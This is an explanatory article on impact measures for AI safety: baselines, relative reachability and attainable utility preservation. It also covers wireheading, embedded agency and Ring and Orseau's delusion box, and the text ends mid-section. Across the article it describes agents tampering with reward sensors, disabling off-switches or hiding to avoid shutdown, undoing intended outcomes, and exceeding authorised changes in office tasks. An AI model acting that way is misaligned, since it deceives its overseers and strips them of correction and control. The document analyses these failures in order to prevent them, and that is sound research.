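# Wireheading and embedded agency as problems for impact measures in AI safety

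## What are impact measures, wireheading and embedded agency?

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI agent's behaviour changes the world. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward as a penalty, so that the agent does its task without changing much else. Wireheading and embedded agency both bear on whether this penalty works. Wireheading happens when an agent raises its measured reward by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the task. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they act on, as all real robots and running programs are.

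### Side effects and the case for a general penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose job is to carry a box across a room with a vase of water on the shortest path. The robot earns reward only for moving the box. A detour takes longer, so the plan that earns the most reward goes straight through the vase. The robot can choose this plan without malfunctioning, because its reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, and so even a tiny saving of time outweighs keeping the vase intact.

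A designer who foresees the accident can add a penalty for broken vases. But a room holds many other things that the robot might damage, such as electrical sockets it might short-circuit or walls it might dent, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalize them all. They suggest an "impact regularizer" instead, which penalizes change to the environment in general. They also argue that side effects are more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot paints or cleans, so one good penalty might work for many robots. And they expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the present state of a room or a city partly reflects what people want. They concede that a robot need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes, but a penalty on all change would penalize that side effect too.

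"Change" must also be measured against a baseline. If the designer compares the present with the starting state, the robot has an incentive to resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider comparing the present with what would have happened if the robot had stayed passive. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this kind of baseline, in which the agent takes no action, as common in the later literature. But passivity can also cause harm, for example when a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

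Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, say that the designer of an impact measure needs a default world for comparison, a way to measure distance from it, and a model that predicts what an action will do. They illustrate the purpose of impact measures with a puzzle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Only a very powerful system could make two such strawberries. The impact penalty has to keep that system from doing anything else, and the hope is that this might be easier than teaching it all of human values.

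Software agents already cause more mundane side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the test's designers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared the list with what the model did. The model made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one example, it commented on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, since the test counts any change the model makes before asking a clarifying question as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

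Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could list every forbidden change. This test instead lists the permitted changes for each task and counts any other change, except routine bookkeeping, as a violation. That method needs a complete record of what the agent changed, which is available in email and calendar software but not in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

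Work on impact measures uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. At each time step the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. A reward function assigns a number, called the reward, to each state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid as its running example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around the grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

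Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The Q-value of an action is then the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[ R(*s′*) + γ · max Q(*s′*, *a′*) ]

Here E stands for the average over the states that might come next, and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there.

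Suppose delivering the box earns 1 point, once, with γ = 0.9. The path through the vase takes three steps and the detour takes five, so their first steps have Q-values of 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. Designers usually also define a null action, written ∅, which means doing nothing. If the robot does nothing for one step and then takes the short path, the null action's Q-value is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The robot breaks the vase because the path through it has the highest Q-value. If the vase breaks on the first step, a penalty of about 0.16 at that moment is enough to make the detour the better plan. One of the main proposals for such a penalty, attainable utility preservation, compares an action's Q-value with that of the null action for goals other than the task.

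All this assumes that the state is known. A real robot has only its history, which is the sequence of its past actions and observations, such as camera frames. Different states can be compatible with the same history. If the camera faces the wall while the box swings round behind the robot, the history is the same whether the vase fell or not.

This matters because an impact measure is usually defined as a function of states, but a machine has to calculate it from a history or from the beliefs the agent has formed from that history. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises this as a practical objection, arguing that existing impact measures suit simple settings such as grid worlds but are hard to apply to agents in open-ended environments that nobody can observe in full. A more serious problem than missing data is that the agent's own actions also determine what it observes.

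### Wireheading

The idea of wireheading goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir of the psychologist, describes how Olds, then at McGill University, tried to stimulate a region of the brain that controls sleep. In one rat the electrode missed that region, and the rat kept going back to the corner of its box where the current came on. Olds then starved it for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food in both arms and the current halfway down one of them. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food. Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, published the finding as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

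Later rats had a pedal and could switch on the current themselves. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks to reach the current than hungry rats did to reach food. The data are more mixed than retellings in the AI literature, which tend to have the rats forgetting food and sleep altogether. The position of the electrode made a great difference. A rat with one near the front of the brain pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for an hour or the whole day. The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction, where Larry Niven used it from 1969 for people addicted to a current in the brain.

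In an AI system, the reward number takes the place of the electric current that the rats received. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learners in general have an incentive to shortcut the sensor that supplies their reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, contains about the simplest possible case, a grid with one special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by playing as intended. The comparison with the rats is imperfect because experimenters built the pedal and put it in the box, while the worry about capable AI is that the agent will find or build a way to do this on its own.

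Wireheading differs from exploiting a badly written reward, although both produce a high score without completing the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had GPT-5-mini play a boat race on a grid where arrow tiles give reward. The model ended up stepping on and off a single arrow instead of going round the course. It exploited a badly written reward rather than wireheading, since it did not touch any sensor. The reward function worked as designed, but it was a poor proxy for laps.

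Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, make the distinction exact by separating the intended reward R\*(*s*), which depends on the true state, from the implemented reward R̃(*o*), which depends only on an observation *o*. An ordinary action, good or bad, affects the observation by changing the state, while a wireheading action changes how states turn into observations. They classify wireheading as a special case of "reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing what the designer meant. On their account, a designer can fix a badly written reward by writing a better one, but preventing wireheading requires keeping the agent from controlling the reward signal at all.

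Everitt and colleagues identify two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It can change the reward function, for example by installing a forged software update that always returns the maximum reward. It can also corrupt the function's input. In a variant of the grid with rocks and diamonds, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own field of view, which they compare to taping small pictures to part of a camera lens. Some authors use "wireheading" only for changes to the reward function, while others use it for both kinds of interference. The broader use suits the study of impact measures because a penalty also has inputs that an agent could corrupt.

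The line between tampering with observations and ordinary action is not sharp. A robot that turns its head also changes what it observes, and nobody would call that tampering. Everitt and colleagues say that tampering begins when the relation between the observations and the relevant features of the world falls outside the range the designer intended. This definition is sensible, but it depends on an intention that the designer may never have spelled out. Amodei and colleagues give the awkward example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. The same trick works on a penalty. Suppose the box-carrying robot is penalized for every broken vase in its camera image. It can avoid the penalty by walking round the vase, or by breaking the vase and looking elsewhere.

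### Dualistic and embedded agents

This kind of interference is possible because the measuring equipment is an object in the world. The textbook formalism treats reward as something that arrives from the environment, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a sensor or a set of transistors has to compute it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) take this observation much further in *Embedded Agency*, using two characters.

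Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is smart enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself.

Emmy is playing real life. She has no controller, and her decisions are events in the same world as everything else. That world contains her, so it is too large for her to store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings, so she can reason about and change herself, and other things can change her too. It is also unclear what "choosing" means for her, because she will take only one action and would have to explain what it means for that action to be better than the ones she did not take.

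Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. Their model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learner. AIXI exchanges actions for observations and rewards, and considers every environment that a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

A dualistic agent can still wirehead. If AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button, seizing the button is a better plan than pleasing the programmers, since the button is part of the environment. The dualistic picture leaves out the possibility that an action might alter the agent's own body, memory or program.

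Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Everitt and colleagues list the standard formalism's assumptions, including a well-defined state and action at every step and an agent that is free to choose among its actions, and judge that these fit our universe roughly well enough. Demski and Garrabrant hold that free choice is exactly the part that lacks a theory. The disagreement is unusually important for impact measures because most of them require an action that counts as doing nothing and a way to determine what would have happened if the agent had taken it.

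Two questions therefore apply to every impact measure. The first is whether the agent can falsify the data used to calculate its own penalty. Naiff and Goel describe one proposed measure and assume that the agent does not cheat itself by tampering with its own model of the world, an assumption on which the measure depends heavily. The second is whether the penalty still has a definite meaning when the agent is part of what the penalty measures. A robot that rewires its camera or copies its program onto a second machine has changed the world, but whether its penalty increases depends on where the designer set the boundary between the robot and its environment.

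## How does an impact measure compute its penalty?

Most impact penalties share one structure. At each step, the agent's total reward is

R(*s*) − λ · d(*s*, *b*)

R(*s*) is the task reward in the present state *s*, and *b* is the baseline state. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the weight λ sets how much task reward each unit of deviation cancels. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates the baseline from the deviation measure because each can create its own bad incentives. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the weight as a third design choice.

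This formula does not distinguish intended effects from side effects. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the penalty applies to the broken eggs just as it applies to a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the penalty's weight to handle the difference. The large reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from a shorter path should not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

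### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works well when only the agent changes the environment. When other things change too, this baseline leads the agent to resist those changes, a fault called interference. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each action, and a hungry person at the end eats it. The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the penalty rises. The agent can prevent this increase by knocking the dish off the belt on its way to the goal.

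The inaction baseline removes that incentive. Here *b* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal adds nothing to the agent's penalty.

Another of the grids has a vase on the belt, and the vase will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the measure penalizes the agent for it at every later step. If the reward is 50 and the penalty is 1 for each of the 15 remaining steps, an agent that leaves the vase alone after the rescue ends up with 35. It can keep most of the 50 by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "offsetting" for this behavior, in which the agent undoes what the designer wanted.

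*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. Under this baseline, *b* is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Taking the vase off the belt incurs a penalty once, on the same step that earns the reward. One step later, the vase is off the belt in both the actual state and *b*, so the penalty is zero and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back.

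But a comparison that reaches back only one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase, so the measure never penalizes the agent. Inaction rollouts are meant to catch such cases. They use a model of the world to simulate what happens from the present state and from the baseline if the agent does nothing. The vase breaks only in the simulation from the present state, and that difference raises the penalty for putting it on the belt.

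Turner and colleagues give an example in which the rollout greatly increases the penalty. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Its impact is measured with a single auxiliary reward, a goal that the agent is not asked to pursue but that shows what it could achieve. Here, the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a Q-value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing has a Q-value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of only 1 for avoiding shutdown. After a rollout of a few idle steps, the agent is running in one simulation and shut down in the other, so the penalty is close to 250.

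The length of the rollout matters too. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses whatever happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead give each starting point a rollout value:

RV(*s*) = (1 − γ) · [ V(*s*₀) + γV(*s*₁) + γ²V(*s*₂) + … ]

Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*ₖ is the state after *k* idle steps, and V is the value the deviation measure assigns to a state. The penalty compares the rollout values of the present state and the baseline, so it counts effects however late they occur but gives later ones less weight.

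Even with rollouts, stepwise inaction has a drawback, because some offsetting is good. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. The inaction baseline would give it a reason to close the door. Krakovna has since proposed returning to the inaction baseline and giving the task reward in every state where the task remains done, so that the agent keeps receiving reward for the rescued vase and has no reason to break it. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the vase may also lead the agent to accept other side effects. They add that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has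 a reason to avoid shutdown.

Stepwise inaction can also hide a side effect when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which soon crashes if its driver does nothing. An agent driving with stepwise inaction as its baseline would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. Rollouts can also make a safe action look harmful. If an agent jumps and then does nothing in the simulation, it cannot prepare its landing, so the penalty includes a fall that would not really happen. Lindner and colleagues therefore suggest simulating the agent's own policy after the action, or another policy that is better than doing nothing.

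### The world with the AI and without it

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from a different comparison. They want a powerful AI to leave the world roughly as it would have been if nobody had ever managed to switch it on. The AI maximises

U = *u* − μ · Penalty

where *u* is its task and μ is the weight. They put an upper limit on *u*, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact with an enormous gain.

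Comparing the two worlds requires some chance that the AI stays off. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X if the signal arrives and ¬X if it does not. The penalty measures how much the AI's predictions about the world differ between X and ¬X. This baseline is close to the inaction baseline, but an idle AI is still a machine that people can see and react to, while ¬X describes a world in which the AI never started. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest minimizing the effects of the AI's mere existence by sealing it in a box, so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running.

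At the level of atoms the two worlds always differ, and the differences spread with time. What matters is whether they differ in ways that people would care about. "Twenty billion questions" is their first way of drawing that line. The designer chooses a huge and varied list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if every variable has the same value in both. With V for a full set of values, the penalty is

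Penalty = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

A list might have only one variable, whether the Shanghai index closes up or down. If the chance of a rise is 50% without the AI and 53% with it, the penalty is 0.03. If the AI manipulates the market until a rise is 95% likely, the penalty is 0.45. The hope is that an AI cannot gain much power without disturbing at least some of the billions of variables on a full list. A few variables, such as the AI's own electricity use, have to stay off the list because they are too closely tied to X. The whole county's electricity use can be included if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

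As a formula this maximum is fragile. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the penalty in U cannot exceed μ, and μ has to be larger than anything the task can pay. Also, with billions of variables, every particular combination of values may be extremely unlikely with or without the AI. The largest difference could then be minute even if the two sets of predictions hardly overlapped. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a later post on the subject, describes twenty billion questions as a difference in the expected values of many variables between the present state and the baseline. Written as a weighted sum, with *v*ₖ for the *k*-th variable and *w*ₖ for its weight, this is

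Penalty = Σₖ *w*ₖ · | E(*v*ₖ | *s*) − E(*v*ₖ | *b*) |

In this form each variable contributes separately, and adding more of them does not dilute the rest.

The AI estimates the penalty from its own predictions, so nobody has to measure the billions of variables. The variables can also be defined roughly. Armstrong and Levinstein would accept the signal on a particular wire as the definition of the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers, even in worlds where the wire carries noise because the exchange does not exist. The variable is then strictly the signal on that wire, and share prices affect it only as long as the wire reports them.

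In the same paper, Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest checking whether the news that the AI is on changes the expected value of any utility function in a large set. This resembles attainable utility preservation, but their method compares how well each goal is likely to turn out, while attainable utility is how well the agent could do at the goal if it tried.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna's penalty depends on which states the agent can still get to. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

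Reach(*x*, *y*) = max over policies of E[ γᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state the agent can never get to has 0. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the highest probability of ever arriving.

An obvious penalty is 1 − Reach(*s*, *b*), which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. Its trouble is that any irreversible act makes the baseline unreachable and brings the maximum penalty of 1. An agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost. It also has no reason to choose the milder of two irreversible acts, such as pushing a box along a wall instead of into a corner. Relative reachability averages the loss over all states instead:

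d(*s*, *b*) = (1/|S|) · Σ over *y* of max( Reach(*b*, *y*) − Reach(*s*, *y*), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room has two vases, a state records only which vases are whole, and γ = 1. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states by breaking vases. After one vase breaks, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. After both break, it can reach only the state it is in, so the penalty is 3/4.

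This penalty grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds less than the one before. However many vases are in the room, the penalty for breaking *k* of them is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The first adds 0.5 and the eleventh less than 0.0005, because every state counts equally and most of them have already become unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Such weights could make the penalty for the eleventh vase significant, but someone would have to supply information about what is valuable.

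Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count, so the penalty does not rise if the agent opens a locked door and can reach more states. Without discounting (γ = 1), an act that the agent can undo incurs no penalty, while a smaller γ also penalises acts that only make some states take longer to reach. Rescuing the vase on the belt therefore incurs no penalty without discounting, even under the inaction baseline, because the agent could still put the vase back and let it break. The agent then has no penalty to offset.

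### Attainable utility over histories, 2018

Alex Turner, then a researcher at Oregon State University, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in 2018. AUP defines impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Turning the planet into paperclips would have a large impact because little else would then be possible, and so would seizing power, because nearly everything would become easier.

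The 2018 version makes no reference to world states. It uses the agent's history of actions and observations, and it considers every utility function *u* that a computer program could evaluate on such a history, with scores between 0 and 1. After a shutdown every score is 0. For each *u*, Q*ᵤ* is the best expected score that the agent could achieve over a fixed number of further steps. The penalty for an action *a* is

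Penalty(*a*) = Σ over *u* of 2^(−ℓ(*u*)) · | E[Q*ᵤ* after inaction] − E[Q*ᵤ* after *a*] |

ℓ(*u*) is the length of the program for *u* in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple goals count most. Suppose the agent plans to open a door, cross the room and sit down. To price the opening of the door, it compares doing nothing for three steps with opening the door and then doing nothing for two. For the crossing, it compares opening the door and waiting with opening it, crossing and waiting. Both sides of each comparison end at the same time, which lets slow effects appear. Since every action carries its own penalty and no penalty is negative, a later action cannot cancel an earlier one.

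Turner proved that the agent cannot improve its prospects for its own goal without changing its prospects for some other goal. The agent controls its actions completely, so an action can improve its prospects only by making some favourable observation more likely. Other utility functions also give that observation a high score, so their attainable values rise too. The proof guarantees some penalty for any useful action but does not establish its size.

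The size comes from a reference action. The designer builds a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and the penalty for running it becomes the unit of impact. With a budget of *N* such units, the agent maximises

*u*_A − Σ Penalty(*a*) / (*N* · ImpactUnit)

where *u*_A is its main goal and the sum runs over the actions in its plan. As *u*_A is never more than 1, an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1 can never be worth taking. Several rules guard this calculation. The agent adds up penalties for past actions, so that it cannot start each new plan with a fresh budget. It uses the larger of the immediate and the long-term penalty, which catches a temporary gain in ability that would have faded by the end of the plan. If the unit ever comes out as zero, every action except the null action receives a penalty of 1.01, and the agent stops.

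No computer can work through all computable utility functions, so any use of this version would need a shorter list, such as the four in Turner's paint bucket example.

### The paint bucket

An agent stands next to a bucket of red paint. It can knock the bucket over, which permanently paints the neighbouring square, enter a closet through a one-way door, or do nothing. Its main goal is to have the square painted. The penalty uses four goals: the square is painted, the square is not painted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside it. Each goal has a weight of 1/4 and a score of 1 if the agent can still achieve it. The budget *N* is 1 and the impact unit is 0.5.

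| | Do nothing (∅) | Paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable: square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attainable: square not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attainable: agent in closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable: agent outside closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Penalty ÷ (1 × 0.5) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score on the main goal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Net utility | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

If the agent does nothing, all four goals stay achievable. Paint is permanent, so painting the square rules out one goal and gets a penalty of 1/4. Inside the closet, the agent can't reach the paint or get out, so entering rules out two goals and gets a penalty of 1/2. After scaling doubles the penalties, painting is worth 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, while entering the closet is worth 0 − 1 = −1. The agent paints the square and then does nothing, because any further change would add a penalty without earning any reward.

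The result depends on numbers the designer chose. With an impact unit of 0.25, painting would have a scaled penalty of 1 and a net utility of 0, no better than inaction. The list of goals matters just as much. Without the goal of an unpainted square, painting would not close off any goals and so would have no penalty.

### Attainable utility over states, 2019 and 2020

Turner and colleagues replaced the infinite set with a finite list of auxiliary rewards R₁ to Rₙ, defined on states and actions. Each has its own Q-value, Qᵢ:

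PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅) |

SCALE(*s*) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ · PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

The scale serves the same purpose as the paperclip device. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would not change what the agent could achieve, and dividing by the scale ensures that it would not change the penalty either. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, with Q-values of 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 3 and 6.5 if it pushes a crate. The penalty before scaling is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the scale is 4 + 6 = 10. With λ = 0.67, pushing the crate subtracts about 0.10 from the task reward.

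The scale also implies an upper limit on λ in tasks that end at a goal square. When the episode ends, the agent can earn no more auxiliary reward, so all the auxiliary Q-values fall to zero and the penalty equals the scale. Reaching a goal with a reward of 1 then gives a net reward of 1 − λ, and if λ is above 1 the agent never finishes.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, partly to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that expects to be shut down and could hide in the factory to keep its ability to pursue every auxiliary reward. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding. In one of Turner's 2018 examples, a person is 95% likely to switch the agent off, and there are three equally weighted goals, each of which requires the agent to stand in a particular square. If the agent disables the switch, its attainable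 score for each goal rises from 0 to 1 in the 95% of cases where it would otherwise have been off. The penalty is 0.95, or 1.9 after division by an impact unit of 0.5, and no task score can make up for that. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every change can also discourage the agent from improving things.

Krakovna and colleagues also show that their measure, relative reachability, and AUP are both weighted sums of differences in value between the baseline and the present state. Relative reachability uses the reachability of each state as the value and counts only decreases, while AUP uses the attainable value of each auxiliary reward and counts both increases and decreases. Under some conditions, the values in relative reachability are the special case of AUP's values with one auxiliary reward for each state, which equals 1 when the agent reaches that state.

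The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, on the theory that an act like breaking equipment makes almost any goal harder to achieve. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) dropped the scale, averaged the differences over the auxiliary rewards, and used just one auxiliary reward in most of its tests. A neural network produced that reward by compressing the agent's view of 25 by 25 grid cells into a single number. The formula is still written in terms of states, but in this implementation the penalty depends on what the agent observes.

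### The weight

The agent causes side effects if λ is too small and does nothing if it is too large. A natural procedure is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that a designer skips it. For example, a careful plan might have a reward of 5 and an impact of 2, while a destructive plan has a reward of 10 and an impact of 4.2. At λ = 3, both plans score below zero after the penalty, so the agent stays idle. At λ = 2, the careful plan scores 1 and the destructive plan scores 1.6, so the agent chooses the destructive plan. It chooses the careful plan only when λ is between about 2.27 and 2.5.

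A more recent method adjusts the weight while the agent works. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. After each step the weight changes by the rule

λ_new = λ + η · (loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of bad outcomes that the designer will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.05, so the weight holds steady when one step in twenty goes wrong. This spares the designer from guessing λ in advance. However, it requires someone to observe the losses, and it learns from harm only after the harm has happened, which makes it a poor fit for a catastrophe that can occur once.

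### What each measure reads and what it needs

The measures also differ in whether they are indexical, meaning that they depend on what this particular agent could do. Relative reachability and AUP are indexical because their formulas assume that the agent itself will act as well as possible for each state or goal. Twenty billion questions is not indexical, because it counts a change in, say, air pressure the same whether the agent, a machine it built or anyone else makes it, provided that the change would not have happened in the baseline world.

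Every measure in the table needs a weight or budget as well as a model that can predict what would happen under the baseline.

| Measure | What it reads | Indexical? | What else the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| World with the AI on and never on | The AI's predictions about whole worlds | No | A switch with some chance of failing; a way to compare two sets of predictions; a task with a bounded score |
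| Twenty billion questions | Chosen world variables, some of which may be defined by a signal on a wire | No | A very long and varied list of variables, none tied directly to the AI being on |
| Relative reachability | World states | Yes | A set of states to check; a null action; a discount factor |
| AUP, 2018 | Histories of actions and observations | Yes | A null action; a reference action for the impact unit; a planning horizon; in practice, a shorter list of utility functions |
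| AUP, 2019 and 2020 | World states in the definition, observations in the 2020 implementation | Yes | A null action; auxiliary rewards, which may be random; a discount factor |

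## When does an agent gain by tampering with its own sensors?

An agent that can alter its observations may be able to lower its own impact penalty, but theorists first worked out when tampering benefits agents that have a reward but no impact penalty. Their results concern agents that plan to maximise reward, and researchers disagree about whether trained systems do that.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) starts from AIXI, an idealised learner, and adds a device called the delusion box. The box applies a function *d* to each observation from the environment before the agent receives it. At first *d* leaves observations unchanged, but each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action with a new program for the box, so the agent can choose what it will observe. The box stands for any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming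 the hardware that supplies the reward. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

Ring and Orseau ask what four kinds of agent would do with the box. A reinforcement learner receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation, so it can program the box to report 1 forever. The only question is how sure it must be that the box exists. Let *P* be that probability and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P*·r̄ + (1 − *P*), since the agent cannot earn more than 1 even in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

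*P* > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work yields 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. This bound assumes a favorable case for honest work, so an agent might switch to tampering at a much lower probability.

A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the score. Suppose the real goal takes ten steps but two faked observations would satisfy the test. Using the box is then worth *P* · 2⁻² and pursuing the real goal is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box if *P* is above 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%. A prediction-seeking agent scores each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce an easy sequence and no longer has to predict the world.

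Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, avoids constant use of the box. Because it wrote the box's program, it learns nothing about the outside world from the output. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard adds that this conclusion may depend on the box being unable to produce random observations. The demonstrations in *AIXIjs* give some reason to take this condition seriously. Two knowledge-seeking agents that looked for unpredictable observations stopped exploring because of a source of random noise, while an agent that looked for changes in its own beliefs explored normally.

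Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that Ring and Orseau offer "arguments" for these results rather than full proofs. The argument about the reinforcement learner is the simplest, because it only requires comparing two expected rewards.

An agent that uses the box may still act on the world around it. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the environment may replace the agent with a "simpleton" that sets the box to report 0 forever. The reinforcement learner then gets full reward for as long as its program survives, so its best plan is that of an agent whose only goal is survival. It has falsified only its reward, so it can still observe threats, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to falsify their other observations too and lose that ability. Ring and Orseau suggest that a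 goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. An agent could therefore change the world a great deal to protect a reward no longer related to its task.

### The distortion function and the cost of tampering

Everitt and Hutter express the same idea as a distortion of the reward. In their 2016 model, a person or program observes the state *s* and gives it a true reward ř. The agent receives only

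r = *d*(ř)

In a chess game, ř might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With an intact sensor, *d*(ř) = ř. If the agent rigs the sensor to always report a win, *d*(ř) = 1 even when it loses. The distortion *d* is part of the state of the world, so ordinary actions can change it.

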